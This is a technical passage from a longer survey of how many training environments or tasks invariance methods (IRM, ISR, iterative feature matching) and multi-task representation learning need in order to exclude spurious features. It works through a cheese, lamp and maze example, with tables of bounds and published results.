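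In the first collection, the lamp and door measurements have means of (1, 0) in photographs with cheese and (−1, 0) in the others, so only the lamp is informative. In the second collection, the means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so only the door is informative. Neither measurement alone has a stable relation to the label. Their sum, however, averages 1 with cheese and −1 without it in both collections, with a variance of 2 in both, so the direction (1, 1) looks invariant.

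Among classifiers that use the cheese measurement and this sum, the best one adds all three measurements and answers yes if the total is positive. It is equally good in both collections, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. The constraint makes no difference here, because ordinary training on the pooled photographs leads to the same rule. The two collections are mirror images of each other, so ordinary training gives the lamp and door equal weight.

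In a third collection, with mean (−1, 0), the lamp tends to be dim when there is cheese. The table shows the accuracy of three rules that fit the first two collections.

| Rule uses | First and second collections | Third collection |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese only | 69% | 69% |
| Cheese, lamp and door | 81% | 39% |
| Lamp and door only | 76% | 24% |

Even the rule that ignores the cheese beats the invariant predictor on the first two collections. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are at most *d*_e environments and the misleading direction separates the labels better than the invariant features do.

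If training includes the third collection, no combination of lamp and door looks invariant any more. In photographs with cheese, *u* times the lamp plus *v* times the door averages *u* in the first collection, *v* in the second and −*u* in the third. Since the variances are equal, the best classifier is the same in all three only if these averages are the same. That requires *u* = *v* and *u* = −*u*, so both are zero. Mixing in the cheese measurement doesn't help because it adds the same amount to all three averages. IRM must therefore return the rule that uses only cheese.

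A method that could only keep or drop whole measurements would have excluded the lamp using just the first two collections, because the lamp is informative in one and useless in the other. IRM can fail because it is allowed to combine measurements, but it needs to combine them when its input is pixels.

### Comparing the features instead of the classifier

Other methods use the fact that, in this Gaussian model, the invariant features for a given label have the same distribution in every environment. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) proposes two such methods, which first find the invariant directions and then train a classifier on them.

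ISR-Mean averages the positively labeled inputs in each environment and looks for directions in which these averages are the same. In the first two collections, the averages for cheese, lamp and door are (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1). They differ only in the direction of lamp minus door, so both the cheese and the sum of lamp and door still look invariant. Adding (0.5, −1, 0) from the third collection leaves only the cheese. ISR-Mean therefore needs *d*_e + 1 environments, as IRM does, but it makes no assumption about the variances. It also finds the directions with standard linear algebra, which avoids IRM's difficult optimization.

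ISR-Cov compares variances and covariances. In the model, the difference between the covariance tables of two environments, given the label, is

(σ₁² − σ₂²)BBᵀ,

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the two spurious variances and the matrix B describes how the spurious features enter the input. The invariant features cancel out, so the directions in which this difference is zero are the invariant ones. Two environments are enough, however many spurious dimensions there are, if their spurious variances differ. In the example with the lamp and the door, the variances are all equal and the method learns nothing. If the lamp and the door varied twice as much in the second collection, the first two collections would identify the cheese.

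In simulations with five invariant and five spurious dimensions, ISR-Mean matched the invariant predictor once it had more than five environments. ISR-Cov matched it with only two, provided that the spurious variances differed between them. With limited data, ISR-Cov becomes unreliable as the two variances get closer.

Wang and colleagues also applied both methods to the last layer of trained networks. One network had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs with water or land in the background. After ordinary training, its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 63 percent. ISR-Mean raised this to 76 percent and ISR-Cov to 82 percent. For a network already trained to do well on its worst combination, accuracy on that combination stayed at about 91 percent with either method.

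Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, study a less regular model, in which the spurious features may also be correlated. In each environment, the covariance matrix of these features is the sum of one chosen by an adversary and a random one. In each round, the algorithm takes a new group of environments, finds the largest set of directions in which the covariances, given the label, match across the group, and discards the rest. With high probability, each round keeps all the invariant dimensions and removes at least about half of the remaining spurious ones, so removing a thousand spurious dimensions takes about ten rounds.

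The paper describes the total number of environments as logarithmic in *d*_e. However, the number its proof requires in each round also grows with the logarithm of *d*_e, so the proven total is closer to the square of that logarithm.

With only two environments, subtracting one covariance matrix from the other would identify the invariant features in this model too. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues give an algorithm that does this but call it extremely brittle and tied to the data model. They consider iterative feature matching more useful in practice because it also works with neural networks. They simulated data with three invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, using between three and 15 environments, all below IRM's threshold, and iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy.

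### What each environment contributes

The table compares these results. Every count assumes unlimited data from each environment. In the third column, there are 1,000 spurious and 10 invariant dimensions, and the representation keeps 10 dimensions.

| Method | Environments needed | Example | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through sets of features | 2 can be enough | 2 | The features are already separate, and any set with a harmful one changes its coefficients |
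| IRM, original theorem | more than *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* | 1,102 | Linear general position |
| IRM, Gaussian model | *d*_e + 1 | 1,001 | Means and variances in general position, and training finds the optimum |
| ISR-Mean | *d*_e + 1 | 1,001 | Means in general position, and invariant features have a fixed distribution given the label |
| Iterative feature matching | order of log *d*_e, up to further logarithmic factors | about 10 rounds with several environments each | Spurious covariances are partly random, and invariant features have a fixed distribution given the label |
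| ISR-Cov | 2 | 2 | Spurious variances differ, and invariant features have a fixed distribution given the label |

The counts differ mainly because the methods get different numbers of equations from each environment. An IRM solution can rely on spurious features through a single direction, and each environment provides only one equation to constrain that direction. This remains true when the covariances are partly random. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with at most *d*_e environments whose means are linearly independent, some purely spurious direction satisfies the IRM constraint.

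Matching covariances is a much stricter requirement over many directions at once than over one. Suppose a set of 500 directions must survive matching among 1,000 spurious dimensions. By a rough count, the set can be adjusted in 500 × 500 = 250,000 independent ways, but each environment after the first imposes 125,250 equations, one for every variance and covariance. Three environments therefore impose more equations than there are adjustments. A single direction has 999 adjustments, and each additional environment imposes only one equation on it, so excluding it in one step would take 1,001 environments. Iterative feature matching avoids this by removing about half of the spurious dimensions at a time. ISR-Cov needs only two environments because its model assumes that the variances change by the same amount in every spurious direction, so the change cannot cancel out in any of them.

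The smaller counts depend on stronger assumptions about the invariant features. IRM requires only that the best prediction from these features stay the same across environments, whereas the matching methods and both versions of ISR require the features' distribution given the label to stay the same. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, X₁ varies more in the second environment, even among cases with the same Y. A method that matches covariances would therefore discard X₁, the only feature it should keep. The same mistake could occur with photographs if the cheese itself looks more varied in one collection.

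A logarithmic number of environments can also be enough for the more ambitious task of recovering latent causes. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that about log *d* environments suffice for *d* latent causes in a linear model, even if each environment alters several unknown causes at once.

Every count also requires environments that differ in the right way. In the example with the lamp and the door, a third collection with mean (2, −1) would add nothing, because lamp plus door still averages 1 in photographs with cheese. The same is true of every mean on the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an adversary could supply any number of such collections without exposing the misleading direction. The theorems treat these cases as exceptions because means drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of falling exactly on that line. But they can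 fall close to it. With a third mean of (0.5, 0.4), the sum averages 0.9 instead of 1, and the best weight for it falls by only a tenth. A small collection of photographs might not be enough to detect that difference, although unlimited data would be.

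## Do more environments exclude spurious features in nonlinear models?

In the linear examples, each new collection of photographs removed one way of combining the lamp and the door into a feature that looks invariant. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this no longer holds once the learner can use nonlinear functions. Each new collection then constrains the predictor only on photographs similar to those it contains, so the predictor can ignore the lamp in photographs similar to the training ones and rely on it in all others. Several experiments still find that two environments are enough to suppress a shortcut, but they test only on kinds of cases that also occurred in training.

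### A predictor with two behaviours

Rosenfeld and colleagues keep their Gaussian model but let the input be any invertible function of the features and let the learner use any function of the input. They study the practical form of IRM, which replaces the exact constraint with a penalty.

They then construct a predictor that defeats the penalty. In the space of spurious features, each collection has one mean for photographs with cheese and one for those without. They draw a ball around each mean, large enough to hold nearly all of that group's photographs. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only the invariant features. Outside them, it uses all the features, with the weights that ordinary training on the pooled data would give them.

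Suppose there are 1,000 spurious dimensions, each with variance 1. A photograph's distance from its mean is then nearly always close to √1000, or about 32. By the paper's formula, balls with a radius of 39 leave out at most one training photograph in 37 trillion. The penalty is roughly proportional to the square of that fraction, so it is practically zero. This predictor may even score better on the objective than the invariant one, because the ordinary rule has a lower loss on the few photographs outside the balls. No realistic dataset would contain a photograph that distinguishes the two predictors.

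If a new collection's means are 30 away from the centre of every ball, the squared distance of its photographs from any one centre averages 30² + 1000 = 1,900, with a standard deviation of about 75. The squared radius of each ball is only 1,500, so nearly all the new photographs fall outside the balls, and the predictor uses the lamp. In 1,000 dimensions, a shift of about one standard deviation in each is enough to produce a distance of 30. (The theorem's own condition is somewhat stricter.) If the new collection also reverses the spurious relations strongly enough, and the ordinary rule worked reasonably well in each training collection, the predictor is wrong on at least about 97 percent of the new photographs.

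The same construction works against several alternatives to IRM, such as penalizing differences in loss between environments. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, object that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the predictor memorize the training ones. However, the theorem requires low overlap only between the new environment and the training environments, which can overlap with each other to any extent.

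A better objection is that the theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it. A network may not tend to change its behaviour at the edge of the training data. But then it is the network's inductive bias that excludes the bad predictor, and the number of environments does not guarantee its exclusion.

### What it would take to cover the space

Rosenfeld and colleagues note that generalization is guaranteed if the training environments approximately cover the space of possible environments. They don't calculate how many environments that takes, but a volume argument gives a lower bound. In the example above, the predictor treats a new collection correctly only if its means are within about 22 of the centre of a ball. If the possible means fill a region with twice that radius, the region has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of one ball in 1,000 dimensions. Each collection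 supplies two balls, so covering the region takes more than 10³⁰⁰ collections.

The bound depends on how many dimensions really vary. If the possible means all lie in a five-dimensional family, the same argument requires only 16 collections. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that with such coverage, ordinary training should do about as well as IRM, so there would be little reason to use IRM.

Restricting the kind of nonlinearity also lowers the number of environments required. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies labels that depend on their causes through a polynomial of degree *p*. With *n* input dimensions, its guarantee requires on the order of *n*ᵖ environments, which is about a million for a cubic polynomial in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants.

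### Infinitely many environments and the wrong predictor

Kamath and colleagues show that the practical form of IRM can miss the invariant predictor even in low dimensions, with just two yes-or-no signals and any number of environments. Suppose the look of the cheese gives the wrong answer in 10 percent of photographs in every collection, while the lamp's error rate, β, varies by collection. β is 0.2 in one training collection and 0.25 in the other.

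The label is 1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. Let the predictor output *a* if both signals indicate cheese and *b* if only the look of the cheese does, with the signs reversed in the opposite cases. The invariant predictor has *a* = *b* = 0.8. Practical IRM requires that rescaling the output would not reduce the loss in any collection, which here means

*a*²(0.9 − 0.8β) + *b*²(0.1 + 0.8β) = *a*(0.9 − β) + *b*(β − 0.1).

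Both sides of the equation are linear in β, so if they agree for two values of β, they agree for all. Using more than two collections therefore adds no constraint. Four predictors satisfy the equation, and the table compares them with ordinary training on the two collections.

| Predictor | *a* | *b* | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
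| Invariant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Trusts the lamp | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Distrusts the lamp | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Practical IRM picks the predictor with the lowest training loss among the first four, and that predictor relies on the lamp. It does worse than ordinary training when the lamp becomes misleading, at β = 0.9. Adding more collections with β below 0.28 doesn't change the choice. IRM switches to the invariant predictor only if the average β in training is between 0.29 and 0.71, where the lamp is a much weaker signal.

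The original definition of IRM doesn't have this problem. It allows the final classifier to be any function of the representation, so the classifier could correct the outputs 0.96 and 0.29 separately in each collection, whereas practical IRM can only multiply both by the same number. These separate corrections would differ between collections. Under the original definition, any two distinct collections are enough to identify the invariant predictors.

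Solving the equation for other error rates shows that the two extra solutions exist only if the look of the cheese is wrong less than about 14.6 percent of the time. Practical IRM therefore fails in this way when the invariant feature is most reliable. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the problem by training neural networks on images of coloured digits, with 100 runs per method and random settings. At the error rates above, practical IRM and ordinary training had about the same test loss. For both methods, the network that best met the method's training objective did about as well as always predicting zero.

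Even the original definition can lead to a poor choice when several predictors are invariant. In another of their examples, two predictors are invariant in every environment. One has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, while the other's loss varies from about 0.455 to 0.50. If training includes only environments where the second has the lower loss, IRM picks it. The harm is small here, but adding more environments of that kind would not correct the choice.

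### When a few environments speak for the rest

Kamath and colleagues also give conditions under which invariance across the training environments extends to other environments. They consider families of environments that depend on a parameter, such as the lamp's error rate. It isn't enough for the probabilities to change continuously with the parameter, because they might start to change in a new way just outside the training range. Even infinitely many environments from one interval can then fail to exclude the wrong predictors.

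The result is much stronger if the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter, which means that a power series describes them near every point. The values of such a function on a short interval determine it everywhere. If there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two environments identify the predictors that are invariant across the whole family, under the original definition of IRM. This is because there are only finitely many ways to group the inputs into features, and for each grouping that isn't invariant, the best predictions differ between almost any two environments. For practical IRM, or for infinitely many inputs, the proof needs a whole region of training environments.

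The Gaussian environments of Rosenfeld and colleagues also vary analytically, but the two results don't conflict, because the positive result requires exact invariance and the predictor with two behaviours violates it by a tiny amount. A learner with finite data, however, has to tolerate small violations. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which practical IRM learns the right predictor and changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might. The exact constraint then led to the predictor that always outputs zero. In high dimensions, the predictor with two behaviours is well within any realistic tolerance.

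### What passing the test identifies

If the features are already separate variables, a learner can test sets of them for invariance even when the label depends on them nonlinearly. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* works out which sets pass with unlimited data. It shows that invariance alone never singles out the set of direct causes if there are other available variables that the label doesn't affect. Adding such a variable to the direct causes leaves the prediction unchanged in every environment, so the larger set passes too.

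Under three assumptions, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain all the label's direct causes and none of its effects. The smallest of these is the set of direct causes. The first assumption is that no environment interferes with the mechanism that produces the label. The second is that the environments differ enough to rule out every set that contains an effect of the label, and the third is that they differ enough to rule out every set that omits a direct cause. The third assumption can fail in ordinary models. For example, if one cause is so strong that the label no longer responds to the others, a set that omits the others may pass.

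With finite data, the paper also needs a margin γ, the least amount by which any failing set departs from invariance. It assumes, rather than proves, a rate at which estimates of the label's distribution improve. The number of samples *n* in the smallest environment must then be at least of order

max{ *s* log *d*, (*E*(1 + √*E*)² log(*KE*/δ)/γ)^(1/(2*b*)) },

where *s* is the number of direct causes, *d* the number of variables, *E* the number of environments, *K* the number of sets tested and δ the permitted probability of error. The exponent *b* is at most 1/2, so halving γ at least doubles the second term. That term also grows with *E*. Going from two environments to five multiplies it by at least 4.5 unless the extra environments increase the margin. More environments help in this bound only if they make the failing sets fail more clearly.

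In simulations with eight variables, three direct causes and five environments, the test accepted between 92 and 100 percent of the larger sets that should pass according to the theory. With 1,000 variables, four direct causes and 2,000 samples, the smallest accepted set matched the direct causes exactly in three of eight runs. A linear version of practical IRM selected four variables in each run, and none was a cause. Two natural test designs wrongly rejected the true causes in 49 and 100 percent of linear cases, against an intended 5 percent. Large differences between environments make invariance informative, but they also make it hard to compare predictions for similar inputs.

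### Comparisons with ordinary training

Ahuja and colleagues made four versions of the coloured digits, the standard test of IRM. Each image shows a red or green digit, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. In the original version, the colour agrees with the label in 90 percent of images in one training environment and 80 percent in the other, but in only 10 percent of test images. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a predictor that uses only the shape has an error of at least 25 percent. The table gives the average test error over ten runs, in percent.

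| How colour becomes associated with the label | Ordinary training, 1,000 images | IRM, 1,000 images | Ordinary training, 60,000 images | IRM, 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label determines the colour | 78 | 77 | 72 | 33 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 65 | 66 | 68 | 45 |
| A mixture of these | 65 | 67 | 60 | 33 |
| Selection of images, with no wrong labels | 47 | 43 | 8 | 10 |

IRM had a large advantage in the first three versions, but only with many images. With 5,000 images, its error in the original version was still 75 percent. In the last version, the shape completely determines the label, so a model trained the ordinary way also learns to ignore the colour once it has enough data.

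Tests on less artificial data were less favourable. According to Kamath and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many methods in the DomainBed benchmark and found that ordinary training, combined with current models and data augmentation, performed as well as the best alternatives. Ahuja and colleagues suggest two explanations. People labelled the images in many of these datasets, so the relation between image and label may hardly vary between environments, as in the last row of the table. The environments' features may also overlap too little for a learner to compare predictions, for example if one environment contains photographs of birds and another contains sketches.

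### Are two environments enough in practice?

Defenders of invariance methods can reply that the theorems describe worst cases, and that two environments are often enough. Arjovsky and colleagues motivate IRM with a two-environment example, in which cows stand in green pastures in 80 percent of the photographs from one country and 90 percent of those from another. That difference should already be enough to identify the pasture as a spurious feature.

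*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence for this view. The experiments combined three collections of texts with three ways of creating a shortcut, such as inserting words that usually match the label. In most cases, the shortcut agreed with the label 70 percent of the time in one training environment, 90 percent in the other, and never in the test. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 7 to 58 percentage points. For example, IRM raised accuracy from 12 to 67 percent when predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, with inserted words as the shortcut. Its advantage tended to grow with the difference between the two environments. When the shortcut still worked, IRM was 2 to 12 points less accurate than ordinary training.

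They also used a natural shortcut, the association between gender and profession in short biographies. The person described had the typical gender for the profession in 99 percent of biographies in one environment and 80 percent in the other, and the test reversed the association. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43 to 79 percent. For attorneys and paralegals it rose from 8 to 47 percent, still worse than guessing.

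These results support the defenders, but they don't contradict the theorems. Most of these tests have essentially one spurious variable, such as colour or gender, and the linear threshold for a single spurious dimension is two environments. Grunenwald and colleagues also trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, so they didn't test the nonlinear case. The coloured-digit tests do use nonlinear networks, but every combination of colour and label already occurs in training, and only the proportions change in the test. No test image lies outside the region that training covers, so the predictor with two behaviours has no advantage there.

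The two environments also have to differ in the right way. Grunenwald and colleagues describe work by Dranker and colleagues (2021) that tested IRM on judging whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text. It helped more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was, but designers can only do this if they already suspect the shortcut.

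Results also depend on the strength of the penalty. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted the names of two actors into film reviews, one mostly in positive reviews and the other mostly in negative ones. With a strong penalty, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57 to 67 percent, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 76 to 72 percent. With a weaker penalty, overall test accuracy improved by less than a percentage point and most of the model's sensitivity to the names remained. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty. They point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose theirs for the coloured digits by looking at performance on the test environment, which a designer can't do when the shift is unknown.

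## How diverse must training tasks be for a new task to be learnable?

Invariance methods look for one labelling rule that holds in several environments. In multi-task representation learning, the rule changes from task to task, and the tasks share only the features that the labels depend on. A learner that already has those features can fit a new task from a few examples. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) proves that learning the features from the training tasks and reusing them on a new task works if the training tasks are diverse enough, and it bounds the data required. This result is relevant to goal ambiguity because a system can't pursue the intended goal if it never learned the features that define that goal.

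### Features that no task uses

Suppose the inputs are photographs of mazes, and the two relevant features are the amount of cheese and the number of traps in each maze. Each task is to compute a different score, such as the amount of cheese or the amount of cheese minus the number of traps.

In the model of Tripuraneni and colleagues, the correct score for a photograph *x* is *f*(*h*(*x*)). The representation *h* turns the photograph into features and is the same for every task, while the function *f* differs. The photographs come from the same distribution in every task. The learner gets *n* labelled examples from each of *t* training tasks and finds the representation and the *t* functions that best fit these examples. It then freezes the representation and fits a new function to *m* examples of a new task.

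If all the training tasks depend only on cheese, they don't determine what else the representation records. A representation that records cheese and traps fits the data just as well as one that records cheese and the brightness of a lamp. A learner with the second representation can't fit a new task about traps, however many examples it gets, because the number of traps can't be inferred from the cheese and the lamp's brightness.

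### The task-diversity condition

The excess error of a representation on a task is the error that remains with the best function on top, minus the error that the true features would leave. A set of training tasks has diversity ν if every candidate representation satisfies

excess error on the hardest new task ≤ (average excess error on the training tasks) / ν.

The designer specifies the class of new tasks. The general definition also allows a small additive error. With a ν of 0.1, a representation that is nearly right for the training tasks can be ten times as wrong for a new one. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that the learner's error on the new task is then at most of order

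(1/ν) √((C_H + *t*C_F)/(*nt*)) + √(C_F/*m*),

up to logarithmic factors. C_H measures the complexity of the class of representations, and C_F that of the functions on top. The term C_H/(*nt*) is the cost of learning the representation, and it falls with the total number of training examples because all the tasks contribute to it. Each task also needs its own function, so *t*C_F/(*nt*) equals C_F/*n* and doesn't fall as tasks are added. The last term is the cost of fitting the new function, which diversity doesn't affect. A learner that ignored the training tasks would need its *m* fresh examples for the representation as well, with an error of order √((C_H + C_F)/*m*).

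When the functions on top are weighted sums of *k* features, each training task has a list α of *k* weights. The outer product ααᵀ is the *k* × *k* matrix of their pairwise products. Diversity is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the average of this matrix over the training tasks.

To see why, suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and a representation misses one direction, given by the unit vector *u*. With squared error, a task with weights α then has a loss of (α·*u*)², so the average training loss is *u*ᵀ*Mu*, where *M* is the average of αα ᵀ over the training tasks. A new task with weights *u* has a loss of 1. The smallest eigenvalue of *M* is the lowest average training loss that such a defect can cause.

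With fewer than *k* tasks, there is always a direction that no task uses, so the diversity is zero. At least *k* tasks are therefore needed. If every list of weights has Euclidean length 1, the *k* eigenvalues add up to 1, so the diversity can't exceed 1/*k* however many tasks there are.

### Ten tasks and two features

Suppose the target is the amount of cheese in nine of ten training tasks and the number of traps in the other. The average outer product has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the diversity is 0.1. An even split gives 0.5, the highest possible value for two features. If the target is the amount of cheese in all ten tasks, the diversity is zero.

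For yes-or-no labels and a linear representation of *d* measurements, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove a bound of order

(1/ν) (√(*dk*²/(*nt*)) + √(*k*/*n*)) + √(*k*/*m*).

The table gives its value for 100 measurements, 100,000 examples per training task and 200 fresh examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the third row, half of the tasks weight cheese by 0.8 and traps by 0.6, and the other half swap these weights.

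| Training tasks | Diversity | Error from the representation | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five on cheese, five on traps | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Nine on cheese, one on traps | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Ten on both, in similar proportions | 0.02 | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| Ten on cheese | 0 | unbounded | none |

Learning the new task from scratch has a bound of √(*d*/*m*), or 0.71, so including one trap task in ten still helps. The ten tasks in the third row don't help, even though each depends heavily on both features, because their scores are so similar that training reveals little about cheese minus traps.

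By this bound, the nine-to-one split needs 25 times as many examples per task as the even split to reach the same accuracy, because the error falls as 1/√*n*. That factor is probably too high. The even split has five times as many trap examples, and sharper bounds for squared error, in which the error falls as 1/*n*, give a factor of five. Replacing four of the cheese tasks with trap tasks would reach the same accuracy without extra data.

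### When the functions on top are not linear

Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, show that linear training tasks can be diverse enough for a more complicated new task, one that applies a neural network to the features. Suppose the new score counts the cheese only in mazes without traps, so it isn't a weighted sum of the two features. A network that computes this score still starts from weighted sums of the features, and diverse linear tasks ensure that the learner can recover each of those sums. The error grows with the number of sums and with how steeply the rest of the network responds to them.

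Transfer can also fail because training on weighted sums determines the features only up to an invertible mixing. A learner may end up with cheese plus traps and cheese minus traps as its two features. This does no harm if the new task fits a new weighted sum to them, but it causes errors if the new task uses the first feature directly as a measure of cheese.

The main negative result concerns nonlinear training tasks. Consider a unit that outputs zero until a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. If the feature vectors and weights have length at most 1 and the threshold is close to 1, the unit responds only when the feature vector points in nearly the same direction as the weights. A task built on such a unit gives no information about photographs whose features point elsewhere, so a representation could map them all to zero without increasing the training loss. A new task that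 depends on their features would then be unlearnable.

The training tasks must therefore cover every direction. With 20 features and units that respond within 30 degrees of their own direction, each task covers about one five-millionth of the directions, so more than five million tasks are needed. If the tasks were linear, twenty would be enough. Xu and Tewari prove that the number of tasks needed for units of this kind grows exponentially with the number of features.

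Xu and Tewari also give a lower bound for other classes of functions, based on the eluder dimension. In its usual form, this is roughly the number of inputs on which two functions must agree before they have to agree on any further input. Xu and Tewari swap the roles of functions and inputs, and count how many tasks must agree on two representations before any further task has to agree on them too. With fewer training tasks than this, some new task can have an excess error at least *t*/2 times the training average. In the extreme case of a finite class of unrelated functions, the new task has to be one of the training tasks, much as a learner that allows any Boolean rule must see every case.

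If every function on top is close to a weighted sum of *q* known functions, then *q* well-chosen tasks are enough.

A single task can count as many tasks if it has many outputs, as image classification does. Xu and Tewari tested this in simulations with a fixed total of 4,000 observed values. Networks trained on more outputs had lower error on the new task. With nonlinear layers between the representation and the training outputs, pretraining no longer helped significantly, and with two or three such layers it did some harm.

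### New inputs and generative models

Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks draw their inputs from one distribution. This assumption fails for most robots, because each policy leads to different states. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) drops it for tasks whose outputs are weighted sums of the features in a nonlinear representation. In that analysis, 1/ν is at most the product of two numbers, one that depends on the weights and one that depends on the inputs.

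The number for the weights depends on the new task. If that task has weights *w*, the number is *w*ᵀ*M*⁻¹*w*, where *M* is again the average outer product. With nine cheese tasks and one trap task, this is 1.1 if the new task is about cheese, 10 if it is about traps, and 5.6 if it weights both equally. If all ten training tasks are about cheese, the number is 1 for a new cheese task, even though the diversity for arbitrary new tasks is zero. A designer who knows roughly what the new task will be can therefore use less diverse training tasks.

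The number for the inputs is 1 if all tasks have the same input distribution. It grows if the new inputs vary more than the training inputs in ways a wrong representation would miss. With a linear representation, it is 4 if the trap count has four times the variance in the new photographs and nothing else changes. A new task about traps then has a combined factor of 40. If the new inputs don't overlap with the training inputs at all, there is no guarantee, even for a function the learner has already fitted. This is also why the predictor could ignore the lamp near its training data but not elsewhere.

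The bound also applies with fewer examples per task. Earlier results required at least on the order of *d* examples per task, while the result from Zhang, Lee and colleagues requires only on the order of *k* if there are many tasks. Successive observations from one robot are dependent, which raises this minimum but doesn't change the error rate.

They also show how to estimate diversity for a given representation, by dividing its average excess error on the training tasks by its excess error on the new task. The estimate converges to the right value if the labels contain no noise. But it requires labelled examples of the new task, so it can't be computed for a task that nobody has thought of.

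*Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves similar bounds for conditional diffusion models, which generate an output from a given condition by removing noise step by step. For example, the condition might be a robot's camera image and the output its next action. The tasks share an encoder that turns the condition into features. If the training tasks are diverse, the error from the encoder falls as the total number of examples grows.

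Cheng and colleagues say diversity is hard to verify in practice, so they also consider training tasks drawn at random from the same distribution as the new task. The error from the encoder then falls only as the number of tasks grows. With ten tasks, using a million examples of each instead of a thousand does not reduce this error, because ten tasks are still a small sample of the distribution.

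One of their theorems, which covers robots that imitate experts with different rewards and dynamics, bounds how far the learned policy's return falls short of the new expert's. If the state has *D* dimensions, the part of the bound due to the encoder shrinks in proportion to the number of tasks raised to the power −1/(*D* + 2). With ten dimensions, halving that part takes 4,096 times as many tasks. Under the diversity condition, it instead takes 4,096 times as many examples in total, which could come from the same tasks. In both cases the learner also needs demonstrations from the new expert, its only evidence of what that expert wants.

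Newer work still requires the training tasks to use every shared direction. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) applies this requirement to models of dynamical systems whose tasks share both input and output features, so the training tasks must use both. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) studies tasks that arrive one after another. Some earlier analyses of this setting assumed that the first tasks were diverse enough for all later ones, but this paper's method updates the representation whenever it is insufficient for a new task.

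### Choosing which tasks to train on

If the learner has some examples of the new task, it can concentrate on the most relevant training tasks, much as an observer can choose the mazes that reveal most about an expert's reward. *Active Multi-Task Representation Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2022) writes the new task's weights as a linear combination of the training tasks' weights, choosing the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares. The size of each coefficient measures how relevant that training task is, and the learner draws examples from the task in proportion to the coefficient's square.

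Suppose a learner trains on nine cheese tasks and one trap task, and the new task is about traps, so only the trap task is relevant. By Chen, Du and Jamieson's bounds, sampling all ten equally needs ten times as much data as sampling only the trap task. If the learner doesn't know how relevant each task is, it estimates this in rounds while still drawing some examples from every task. Chen, Du and Jamieson prove that this never does worse than equal sampling, but they assume that the training tasks together use every feature. Ten cheese tasks wouldn't meet that assumption, and the learner couldn't learn about traps from them however the data were divided.

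*Active Representation Learning for General Task Space with Applications in Robotics* (Chen, Huang et al., 2023) extends the method to a continuous range of tasks, such as flying a drone at any wind speed. After a short warm-up that explores every dimension of the task space, the learner needs only about *k* representative tasks to learn features for any new task. In the linear case this doesn't reduce the total number of examples, but using fewer tasks helps when each one requires setting up a wind tunnel again. If the target tasks are known in advance, the method can also reduce the number of examples. In a pendulum simulation, choosing training tasks for a known target lowered the error by up to 20 percent compared with choosing them at random.

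Two other papers support using fewer tasks. *Improved Active Multi-Task Representation Learning via Lasso* (2023) finds that drawing the same total number of examples from fewer tasks can be better. *Coreset-Based Task Selection for Sample-Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a large pool in which only a few tasks are informative. For a target accuracy of ε, selecting those tasks reduces the number of samples by a factor of order 1/ε, or about a hundred if ε is 0.01. These savings come from preparing for particular tasks, so a representation trained this way may lack features that an unforeseen task needs.

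### Learning a feature and pursuing it

Even the highest possible diversity doesn't determine which feature a system will pursue. Suppose the two features are now the mouse's distance to the cheese and its distance to the top-left corner. The target is the first distance in five training tasks and the second in the other five, with the cheese in many different places. The diversity is 0.5, and the learner acquires both features. The designer then fits a new score, meant to be the distance to the cheese, on 200 fresh pictures that all show the cheese in the corner.

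In these pictures the two distances are equal, so every weighted sum of them whose weights add up to 1, including the corner goal, fits perfectly. The representation is correct, but the function on top of it would remain ambiguous even with more diverse training tasks.

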